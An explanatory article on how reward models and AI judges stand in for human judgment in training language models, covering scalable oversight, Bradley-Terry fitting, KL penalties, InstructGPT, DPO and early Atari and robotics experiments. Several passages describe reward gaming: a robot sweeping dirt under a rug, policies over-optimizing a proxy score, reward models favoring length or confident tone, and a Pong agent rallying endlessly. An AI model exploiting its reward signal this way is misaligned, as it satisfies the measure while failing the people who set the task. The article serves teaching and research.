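# Turning scarce human judgment into training signal with reward models and AI judges

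## Why human judgment is scarce in training, and what amortizing it means

Reward models and AI judges are programs that evaluate the outputs of other AI systems in place of people. Developers use them mainly to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. For many tasks the score should come from a person, because no formula can determine whether an essay is persuasive or advice is good. But training requires scores far faster than people can give them. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments and train a reward model to predict them, then use it to score everything else. Alternatively, they use an existing language model as an AI judge, which reads the outputs and grades them, usually after writing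 out some reasoning.

Either way, a small amount of human judgment has to cover a very large number of outputs. How well it does so depends on how good the judgments were and on how accurate the score remains once training optimizes for it.

### A summary writer in training

Suppose a developer wants a model that writes short summaries of forum posts, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The model could write an enormous number of different summaries of a given post, and it assigns each one a probability. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. The reward is a number assigned to a post and summary together, and it is higher for better summaries. In one training step, the policy writes summaries for a batch of posts, something assigns each summary a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make summaries with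 higher rewards more probable and the others less probable. The adjusted policy then writes a new batch.

Human scoring takes so much time because the policy writes a new batch of summaries at every step, so nobody can score them all in advance. Suppose, for illustration, that a run has 2,000 steps of 500 summaries each, or a million in all. At one minute per judgment, scoring them would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. Twenty thousand judgments would take about 330 hours, which one person could do in two months.

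One minute per judgment is, if anything, a low estimate. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, each recording which of two summaries a person preferred, and report that the training set took thousands of labeler hours. If "thousands" means at least two thousand, each comparison took at least 1.85 minutes on average. Each recorded judgment is a label, and the number of labels a developer can afford is the label budget.

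### What a label costs

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, at 2026 prices. A million labels would therefore cost at least about a million dollars. A large developer could pay that once, but it would have to pay again for every training run, and teams make many runs with different settings before they keep one.

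The delay may be a worse problem than the cost, because training cannot take its next step until the scores are in. A hundred labelers working at once would need five minutes to score a batch of 500, so the 2,000 steps would take about a week of working day and night. In practice, labels arrive more slowly. In a typical contract, according to Lambert, the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks; a smaller contract costs about $500,000, and the buyer should expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. Buyers who want labels in mathematics or programming have to book weeks ahead.

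Expert judgment costs more, though the price depends heavily on how one counts. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers evaluated AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, giving 1,539 scores against written criteria and 1,530 comparisons. The paper values their time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgment. This is an estimate, not the amount actually paid. Many of the lawyers worked for free, and the calculation assumes rates of $1,000 an hour for those who came through partner firms and $125 for those who came through Snorkel AI, a data company. Even at the lower rate, $16 pays for less than eight minutes. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built from real professional tasks, experts needed over an hour on average for each comparison. At that pace, a million comparisons would take one professional some 500 years of full-time work, and 20,000 would take ten.

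Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data-labeling companies' 2024 revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs of that year's leading models. This ratio overstates spending on human judgments relative to computing, because developers also buy worked answers and problem sets from these companies, and the computing figure excludes data-center construction and the research that precedes a final run. The paper's two case studies also assume, rather than measure, a cost of $100 per expert data point. Still, the estimate suggests that human data is not a negligible expense.

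Labels produced by a language model are usually much cheaper than human ones. Lambert puts the cost of a label from a frontier model at less than a cent. In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated six cents for a model's label and 67 cents for a human's on the same task. The gap can be much narrower when an expensive model replaces crowdworkers rather than highly paid experts such as lawyers. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowdworkers together cost about £0.41 per example for the fairly simple task of marking which features of a thing a text praises or criticizes. A model on the researchers' own machines would have cost at most a quarter of a cent per example, but GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, would have cost about 36 cents.

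### "Scalable oversight," in 2016 and since

This research problem is known as "scalable oversight" and traces fairly clearly to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed it among five practical problems and illustrated it with an office-cleaning robot. The robot's owners want it to maximize something like how happy a user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result, but users can't spend that long on every training example. The robot therefore has to learn from signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns from visible dirt may sweep the mess under the rug. The paper suggested combining a limited number of evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect stand-in, which the system might itself learn.

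The paper offered a formal version, semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its episodes (an episode is one complete attempt at the task), but its performance is judged on all of them. The rewards it sees are chosen at random in the random variant, while in the active variant the agent can request the ones that would teach it most. The authors expected that learning only from the labeled episodes would be very slow, so the challenge is to learn almost as fast as if every episode were labeled. One approach they list is to train a model to predict the missing rewards, in effect a reward model, and give less weight to the predictions it is less sure of. As a first test, they proposed showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and then moving to Atari video games.

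They also said that the agent must learn both a stand-in and when it is valid. For example, visible dirt is a good measure of cleanliness as long as the robot doesn't hide dirt under rugs.

Later writers changed the meaning of "scalable oversight". Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as the supervision of systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The problem is then that supervisors may be unable to tell good work from bad, rather than that they lack the time to check it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and says there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. This can be true only under the 2022 definition, because the 2016 definition includes reward models trained on human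 labels, which developers were already using for early versions of Claude and for Llama 2.

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that discussion of scalable oversight has focused too much on judgments that people cannot make at all. He thinks the more central case is an AI whose actions a person could assess individually, given enough time, but which takes too many for anyone to spend that long on each. A reply under the essay gives the example of an AI that submits a change to a large code base. A reviewer who studied the surrounding code, the tests and the AI's working could say how good the change is and whether it opens a security hole, but reviewers cannot do this for every change. The developer has to choose how much human labor to put into each action, and that determines how subtle a flaw the reviewers will catch.

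Shlegeris concedes that the distinction between "too expensive to check" and "impossible to check" disappears at the extreme, when checking one action would use up the whole project's budget. He expects most actions that matter in practice to fall well short of that, at least for AI systems not much more capable than people. Amortization can help with these actions by extending judgments that people are able to make to many more cases. If the labelers could not answer the questions, a model trained on their labels can only learn to copy their guesses.

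According to the essay, oversight can fail because a budget buys too few labels (low throughput) or because the labels arrive too late (high latency). A developer may well have enough money to fix the first problem and still face the second. The essay also suggests that if larger models learn more from each reward, the best plan may be to collect far fewer labels and spend far more on each. The million judgments in the example reflect how developers train now, and they may not always need so many.

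### Amortization and its two ratios

Accountants amortize a machine by spreading its purchase price over the years it is used. Amortizing human judgment means spreading the cost of a fixed set of labels over the many automatic judgments made by a model trained on them or guided by them. If 20,000 labels produce a reward model that scores a million summaries, the labeling cost per summary is one-fiftieth of the cost of a label.

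That fifty is the reuse ratio, the number of automatic judgments issued per human label. It is easy to compute but measures almost nothing about quality, since a developer can double it by letting the training run twice as long. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported that people had given feedback on less than 1% of an agent's interactions with its environment, a percentage that by itself measures reuse.

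Developers want to know the savings ratio, which measures how many human labels amortization saves for the same final quality, as people would judge it. It compares two counts: the labels needed to reach a chosen quality if a person scores every output, and the labels needed with a reward model or an AI judge, including any used to check the judge. The ratio is the first count divided by the second. If amortized training never reaches the chosen quality, there is no ratio to report, however many automatic judgments it used.

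More automatic judgments may not add much evidence, because they are not independent. When a thousand people each misjudge a summary occasionally, many of their errors cancel. But if a reward model overrates long summaries, a thousand more scores from it will repeat that error rather than average it out.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, come close to measuring the savings ratio directly. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, and a larger one, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan experiments in AI safety research. They first trained each model with an expert scoring every output, using up to roughly 100,000 scores, and counted the resulting gain as 100%. They then replaced the expert with a copy of the model being trained, given only the expert's instructions. This judge needed no expert labels and could issue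 any number of scores, so reuse was unlimited. It recovered 8% of the gain on stories and 39% on research plans, and would have recovered less if the researchers had not used expert checks to stop training once quality began to fall.

Fine-tuning the judge (training it further) on fresh written feedback from the expert did much better. It recovered the whole gain with a third of the expert samples on stories and a tenth on research plans. Those savings ratios of three and ten are useful but far below the hundreds or thousands that reuse can reach. The paper also reports recovering up to 35% of the gain on stories with 50 times fewer samples, by improving only the judge's instructions. That comparison uses the number of samples in the full run. A run with direct expert scoring would presumably have passed the 35% mark well before its end, so 50 is not the savings ratio.

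The expert was a stronger language model (Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5) standing in for a person. It wrote out detailed reasoning with every score, and judges trained on the scores alone held up much worse. A human expert who had to write that much would take longer on each label, so using three or ten times fewer samples may not reduce the expert's hours by as much.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and the distance between policies

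When a model does the scoring, we need to distinguish two rewards. The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, which here comes from the reward model. The gold reward is the judgment it stands in for, which is what a careful person would say about the same summary. Because gold judgments are expensive, experimenters often use a larger model to supply them, as Ye and Benton did. The proxy reward is available for every summary but the gold reward for only a few, so a developer who watches only the training curve sees just the proxy reward.

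The two tend to agree on summaries like those that people labeled. Training moves the policy away from those, and researchers measure how far with the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). Write π₀ for the policy before training, π for the policy after, x for a post and y for a summary. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over summaries y drawn from π.

The ratio in brackets is how many times more probable training has made a summary. If the policy has not changed, every ratio is 1 and the KL divergence is 0. If the policy now writes only summaries that training has made twice as probable, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit.

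The simplest way to optimize a proxy involves no training at all. In best-of-n the policy writes n summaries of a post and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the starting policy has an exact formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, rank every summary the policy might write by proxy reward, and let u be the share that scores lower than a given one. For a summary drawn at random, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the probability of a summary at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the selected summaries, ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u), and the average of ln u among them works out at −1/n. With n = 16 the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats; with n = 1,000 it gives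 about 5.9. (It assumes that no two summaries tie. With ties the true value is lower.)

The formula does not include the reward model, so picking the best of 16 samples by a fixed but meaningless scoring rule also moves the policy by 1.8 nats. KL divergence measures only the amount of optimization, so the gold reward is needed to tell whether the outputs improved.

Reinforcement learning can go much further than best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues show samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250, for which best-of-n would need about e²⁵¹ draws. To hold the policy back, they subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score r:

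R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

The deduction, averaged over the policy's summaries, is β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The deduction is meant to discourage the policy from settling on a single kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. If β is too small, training leads to over-optimization, where proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls.

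### The argument in four premises

The case for amortization is an argument that developers seldom write out. Its conclusion is that training on automatic scores produces outputs that people would judge better, for far fewer human labels than direct scoring would take. It needs four premises:

1. The labels reflect what people want.
2. A model fitted to the labels predicts the judgments that people would give on outputs nobody has rated.
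3. The model stays right on the outputs that training selects.
4. A small further supply of labels suffices to notice and repair the failures that remain.

Collecting more labels does not help much if the labels don't reflect what people want. If labelers in a hurry favor whichever summary sounds more confident, training on more of their labels produces a reward model that favors confidence more reliably. It is also not entirely clear when a label reflects what people want. The labelers Stiennon and colleagues hired agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

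A developer can test the second premise in an afternoon by checking how often the fitted model predicts held-out labels. A good result is only weak support for the third premise. Suppose one summary in a thousand has a flaw, such as an invented detail, that the reward model scores above everything else. The flaw barely lowers accuracy in a test on ordinary summaries. Best-of-16 returns a flawed summary 1.6% of the time, which might still escape notice. Best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time with the same reward model, because it selects from more candidates.

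Nobody expects the third premise to hold without exception, so the fourth has to cover the cases where it fails. The word "small" in the fourth premise is important because labels used to monitor the judge come out of the same budget as labels used to train it. In the experiments where Ye and Benton improved only the judge's instructions, they checked for over-optimization after every 50 training steps, collecting about 100 fresh expert judgments each time. Most of their expert samples went into these checks and choosing between candidate judges. They checked this often because they had found over-optimization difficult to reverse once it had set in.

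## How a reward model is built from human comparisons

Early attempts to train text generators by reinforcement learning used a formula as the reward. ROUGE, for example, scores a summary by how many words or phrases it shares with a human-written one. According to *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), such rewards led models to write disfluent text that scored well. A reward model replaces the formula with a neural network fitted to people's choices.

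### From a language model to a scoring model

The developer starts with a language model pretrained to predict the next word across a huge body of text and fine-tunes it on human-written summaries. The fine-tuned model can write passable summaries and serves as the starting policy, π₀. The developer then samples two or more summaries of the same post, and a labeler picks the best one.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a list of numbers that encodes the text so far, and its last layer converts this list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, the developer replaces that layer with a scalar head, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and sums the results into a single score. The score usually comes from the last token, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*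 (2023) describes, because the model hasn't processed the whole output until then.

The head, the layer that outputs the score, is tiny compared with the rest of the reward model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built their reward model on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which represents each token as a list of 1,280 numbers. The head needs one weight for each number in the list, so only about 1,280 weights had to start from random values.

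### The Bradley-Terry model

The labels are choices and the model produces scores, so fitting it requires a rule that connects the two. The standard one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of summary y for post x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

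where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts a 73% preference, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%.

Fitting the model means finding weights that make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison, the cross-entropy loss is

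loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the summary the labeler preferred and y_l is the other one. Suppose the model gives one summary 1.2 and another 0.2, which predicts a 73% preference for the first. If the labeler did choose the first, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler chose the second, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons.

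A label that agrees with the prediction widens the gap a little, and one that disagrees narrows it by more. In the example, these two pulls have strengths of 0.27 and 0.73, so if 73% of labelers prefer the first summary, they cancel and the gap stays at 1. The gap therefore reflects how often people prefer one summary to another, which isn't quite the same as how much better it is. A trivial improvement that everyone notices produces a larger gap than an important one that divides the labelers.

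The formula also assumes that a single score for each response can represent people's preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that labelers with different views can produce cycles, in which most prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. No set of single scores can reproduce such a cycle.

### Why only differences count

Adding 5 to the score of every summary of a post changes none of the predicted probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between those scores. The comparisons therefore leave one number per post undetermined. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this number doesn't affect which policy is best, because a bonus given to every summary of a post favors none of them. But if a summary of one post scores 3 and a summary of another scores 1, that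 is weak evidence that the first is better, since no labeler compared them.

The arbitrary offset can still make training updates noisier. If every summary scored around 50, the learning algorithm would have to detect differences of 1 or 2 among large rewards. Developers therefore shift the scores, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they set the average score of the human-written reference summaries to 0.

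Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the scores to have a variance of 1. The scale matters because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. In some experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. Without a fixed scale, each retraining could have made the penalty weaker or stronger relative to the reward, even with the same β.

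### Comparisons instead of ratings

Labelers compare outputs instead of scoring each one out of ten. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people had difficulty making fine distinctions consistently when giving absolute scores, while tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Christiano and colleagues also found comparisons easier for people in some domains. A generous labeler and a harsh one may give very different scores but still agree on which of two summaries is better. Comparisons are also less affected if a labeler's standards drift during a session.

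The disadvantage is that comparisons don't measure absolute quality. If both summaries invent a fact, the label records only which one the labeler preferred.

### The objective the policy is trained on

Once the reward model is ready, the developer trains the policy π to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The average is over prompts x from a fixed collection and outputs y generated by the current policy. The second term is the KL penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used to keep their policy close to its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this objective as typical and notes that implementations usually apply the reward at the end of the output and spread the penalty over its tokens.

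Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep text coherent and on topic. When they trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful style, they relied on the penalty for this and asked labelers to judge only the style. They found that runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences from π₀, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training, by up to 2% at a time, to keep the divergence near a target.

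The policy that maximizes the objective has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies the starting policy's probability for each output by a factor that grows with the output's score. If one output scores 1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible output, so developers use reinforcement learning to approach this policy gradually.

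Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly, and that an ordinary classifier can do this in place of the Bradley-Terry model. Correct ranking is enough for best-of-n but not for the KL-penalized objective, where the sizes of the gaps between rewards determine how far the policy shifts toward each output.

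### InstructGPT

OpenAI used the whole procedure to train InstructGPT, a general assistant and a predecessor of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to 12,725 training prompts. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers to get the starting policy.

The contractors then ranked outputs for 33,207 training prompts, with four to nine outputs per prompt. Ranking K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or between 6 and 36 per prompt, and the labeler has to read the prompt only once. The total is roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties, which the team dropped. But comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily, so they provide less information than the same number of independent ones. When the team shuffled them as separate examples, the reward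 model overfitted in a single pass through the data. The team fixed this by keeping all the comparisons from a prompt in one training step.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even though the largest policy had 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could predict the labels somewhat better, but it was less stable to train and would have needed far more computing power to use.

For the last stage, the team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In each run, the policy produced 256,000 outputs, one per episode, in response to about 31,000 prompts. These prompts needed no human answers or rankings. The team also trained the final version of InstructGPT on some ordinary pretraining text, because without it the policy got worse at some standard language tasks.

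The team set β to 0.02. At the exact optimum, if one output scored 1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's would be e⁵⁰ times what it was under the starting policy. The penalty alone would therefore hardly have kept the policy near its starting point, and the limited length of the run presumably did much to keep it there.

A single training run produced only about eight automatic scores for each ranked prompt, but the team used the same reward model to train policies of three sizes, so the labels supported several runs.

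The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed with one another on 77.3%. To find out whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the unfamiliar group 69.6% of the time. This supports the second premise, at least for new labelers judging outputs of a familiar kind. The reward model matched a labeler's choice about as often as another labeler would have. (A model that always predicted the majority's choice could do better than that, because individual labels are noisy.)

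Labelers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to follow. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. However, the team told contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because the team cared most about those. The first premise requires labels to reflect what the developers want, and even in this successful case they did not fully do so.

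### Fitting the policy to the comparisons directly

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

The term with Z(x), which is so hard to compute, is the same for every output to a given prompt. It therefore cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

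loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)] − β ln [π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)]).

Apart from β, this loss uses only the probabilities that the policy and its starting version assign to outputs people have already compared. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred summary and halved that of the other. The difference inside the brackets is then 0.5 × ln 4, or 0.69, which gives a predicted probability of 67% that people choose the preferred summary, and a loss of 0.41. Before training, the predicted probability was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

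DPO is much simpler to run because the developer doesn't have to train a reward model, sample outputs during training, or keep a reinforcement learning algorithm stable. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters and report that it did at least as well as PPO in summarization and single-turn dialogue.

Plain DPO trains the policy only on the pairs that people compared, and it leaves the developer with no separate reward model to score the policy's later outputs. It therefore couldn't use InstructGPT's unlabeled prompts. A separate reward model can also be reused to train a policy of another size, and the developer can check it against fresh labels before training on it.

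A policy trained with DPO contains an implicit reward, β ln [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], which can score new outputs. Swamy and colleagues compared this implicit reward with a separate reward model of the same size trained on the same data. The implicit reward predicted held-out comparisons less well and was worse at choosing the best of n summaries.

### Why judging may take fewer labels than producing

It is somewhat puzzling that a separate reward model helps, since it contains no information about people's preferences that was not already in the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it leads to the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. The proof assumes that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and that training finds the exact optimum.

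In practice the results differed. Using Pythia, a family of open language models, the researchers trained a policy to write summaries with DPO on human comparisons, and trained a reward model on the same comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 new summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and worst, and a second round of DPO trained the policy on these pairs. The policy improved without any new human labels. A second pass of DPO on the human comparisons could not account for the improvement. The number of new prompts could not account for it either, since nearly tripling them barely helped.

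Their explanation is that judging is often simpler than producing, and that neural networks can learn simple rules from fewer examples. In their maze example, a model that judges routes needs to learn only that good ones reach the goal without passing through a wall, while a policy that finds routes has to learn which way to go from every cell. A reward model that has learned the simple rule narrows the search to policies that score well under it, whereas DPO has to determine the policy from the comparisons alone.

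If they are right, a judge should not need to be as large as the policy. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of n summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy. Gehrmann's evidence from translation is more mixed. CometKiwi, a specialized model from 2022 with 550 million parameters, picked the better of two English-to-Chinese translations in 86% of difficult cases, against 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. For Chinese-to-English translations, it scored 59%, against GPT-4o's 77%.

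The explanation also implies that the advantage should disappear when judging an output is as hard as producing one, and Swamy and colleagues tested this. When they limited summaries to two words, the second round of training raised the policy's win rate by only about one percentage point. They then replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that counts words shared with the reference summary in the same order, and the second round did not help at all. To judge by ROUGE-L, a model would need the reference summary for each post, and a policy that had it could copy it. The same is probably true of legal memos if the only way to check one is to redo the research.

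As the researchers varied the number of human comparisons, direct fitting stayed roughly 10 to 12 percentage points behind training with a reward model, which suggests that the reward model's advantage isn't confined to very small datasets. The researchers expect the gap to close with unlimited labels, since enough comparisons would determine the right policy on their own. These experiments covered only summarization, with GPT-4o judging most of the results, and they don't show what proportion of human comparisons a reward model saves.

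Pretraining further reduces the number of labels needed. A pretrained language model already represents distinctions such as cheerful versus gloomy writing, so the labels mainly have to establish which distinctions people care about. Some developers also train the model on public preference data to teach it more of these distinctions. In the cheerful-story task, Ziegler and colleagues found that 5,000 human choices worked about as well as 20,000. They suggest that such tasks need so little data because pretrained models can learn to classify sentiment from very few labels, as earlier work had shown.

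Pretraining helps less when the model does not already make the relevant distinction reliably, as when a labeler rejects a summary because of one subtly false claim. The tendency to learn simple rules can then mislead the reward model. If labelers usually prefer the longer summary, "longer is better" is much easier to learn than what makes a summary accurate, and a reward model that judges by length may still predict most of the labels correctly.

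## First experiments with sparse human comparisons, 2017 to 2020

Researchers developed this procedure on simulated robots and video games before applying it to language. Games are convenient for testing because they have a score. The experimenter can hide the score from the agent (the program that plays), train the agent on human comparisons instead, and then use the score to check how well it learned the game.

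### Earlier attempts

Researchers were fitting models to human feedback before deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Knox and Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2009. In TAMER, a trainer watches an agent and marks its actions as good, bad or neutral. The system learns to predict these marks, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted mark. The trainer must be able to judge the task but doesn't need to be able to perform it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version with a deep network, in which the agent outperformed its human trainers.

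Other researchers asked for comparisons. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) used pairs of short stretches of behavior, and Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) used whole runs. According to Christiano and colleagues, both methods relied on features a programmer had chosen by hand, which worked for small problems. Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, for example, while the simulated robots in the 2017 experiments had dozens. Wilson's group also tested its method only on simulated answers drawn from its own statistical model.

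In some other systems, the agent learned only while a person gave it feedback. An agent needs thousands of hours of play to master an Atari game, and nobody could supervise all of it.

### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues removed the need for constant supervision by running three processes at once. In the first, the agent acts and learns from the reward model's scores. The second picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behavior and sends them to a person to compare. The third keeps refitting the reward model to the comparisons collected so far. None of the processes waits for the others, so the agent keeps training while the person compares clips.

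Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and labelers took three to five seconds to answer. They could choose either clip, call a tie, or say they couldn't tell, in which case the system discarded the pair. The reward model scored every moment of each clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicted the labeler's choice from the two clips' total scores.

When one clip is obviously better, the formula predicts the labeler's choice with near certainty, so a single mistaken answer produces a very large loss. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the labeler had answered at random. If the formula gives a probability P, the corrected prediction is 0.9P + 0.05. This never falls below 5%, so one mistaken answer adds at most −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss.

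They also trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their scores. To choose which pairs of clips to send the labeler, the system drew ten times as many as it needed and picked those on which the three models' predictions differed most.

The first tests used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a legged robot run. For each task, people compared 700 pairs of clips. The researchers also ran the method with 350, 700 and 1,400 answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 of these synthetic labels, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 they did slightly better. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behavior that usually comes just before success, which makes it easier to learn from.

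Human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, where human labels were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told labelers to prefer a robot that was standing upright. However, each result with human labels comes from a single run, and one of the authors did the labeling on two of the tasks.

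Results in Atari were more mixed. People answered about 5,500 queries for each of seven games, or some five hours of work per game. In most games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse, and often matched agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels beat one trained on the true score. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes a car, so the score gives it little to learn from, but labelers rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

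In Pong and BeamRider, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or nearly matched agents trained on the true score. Each label compared two clips of 25 steps, so the labels covered 165,000 steps of play. An agent trained on the score could receive a reward at each of 50 million steps, about 300 times as many. This is a rough estimate of the reduction in feedback, and the real reduction would be smaller if the agent trained on the score had mastered the game well before the end of its run. People would also have made mistakes that the program producing the synthetic labels did not.

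The method was most useful for tasks that had no reward function. The researchers used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons, and an agent in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars after about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and their evidence of success is video rather than a score.

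"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. That conclusion was reasonable for judgments that an untrained person could make in four seconds, but it does not apply to slower expert judgments, such as a lawyer's assessment of a memo.

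### What happened when labels came only at the start

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels so that human error wouldn't affect the results. In the most important test, they collected all the labels at the beginning of training instead of throughout. The agents performed poorly, even though those playing Atari games had almost as many labels as before (5,000 instead of 5,500). In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

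The early clips came from an untrained agent and presumably showed many missed balls and few winning shots. The reward model could therefore learn that missing is bad but little about what winning looks like. Such a model could be accurate on the behavior it was trained on and still give a poor training signal to a more skilled agent. Collecting labels throughout training avoids this because labelers see the agent's current behavior.

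Choosing questions by disagreement was less successful, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. Clip length mattered a good deal. Reward models trained on comparisons of single frames would have needed many more labels to do as well. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, labelers spent much of their time working out what was happening, so the team used the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length.

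The researchers also tried training the reward model on each clip's exact total reward instead of on comparisons. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because rewards there vary widely in size and are hard to predict as numbers. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

### Demonstrations and frozen reward models

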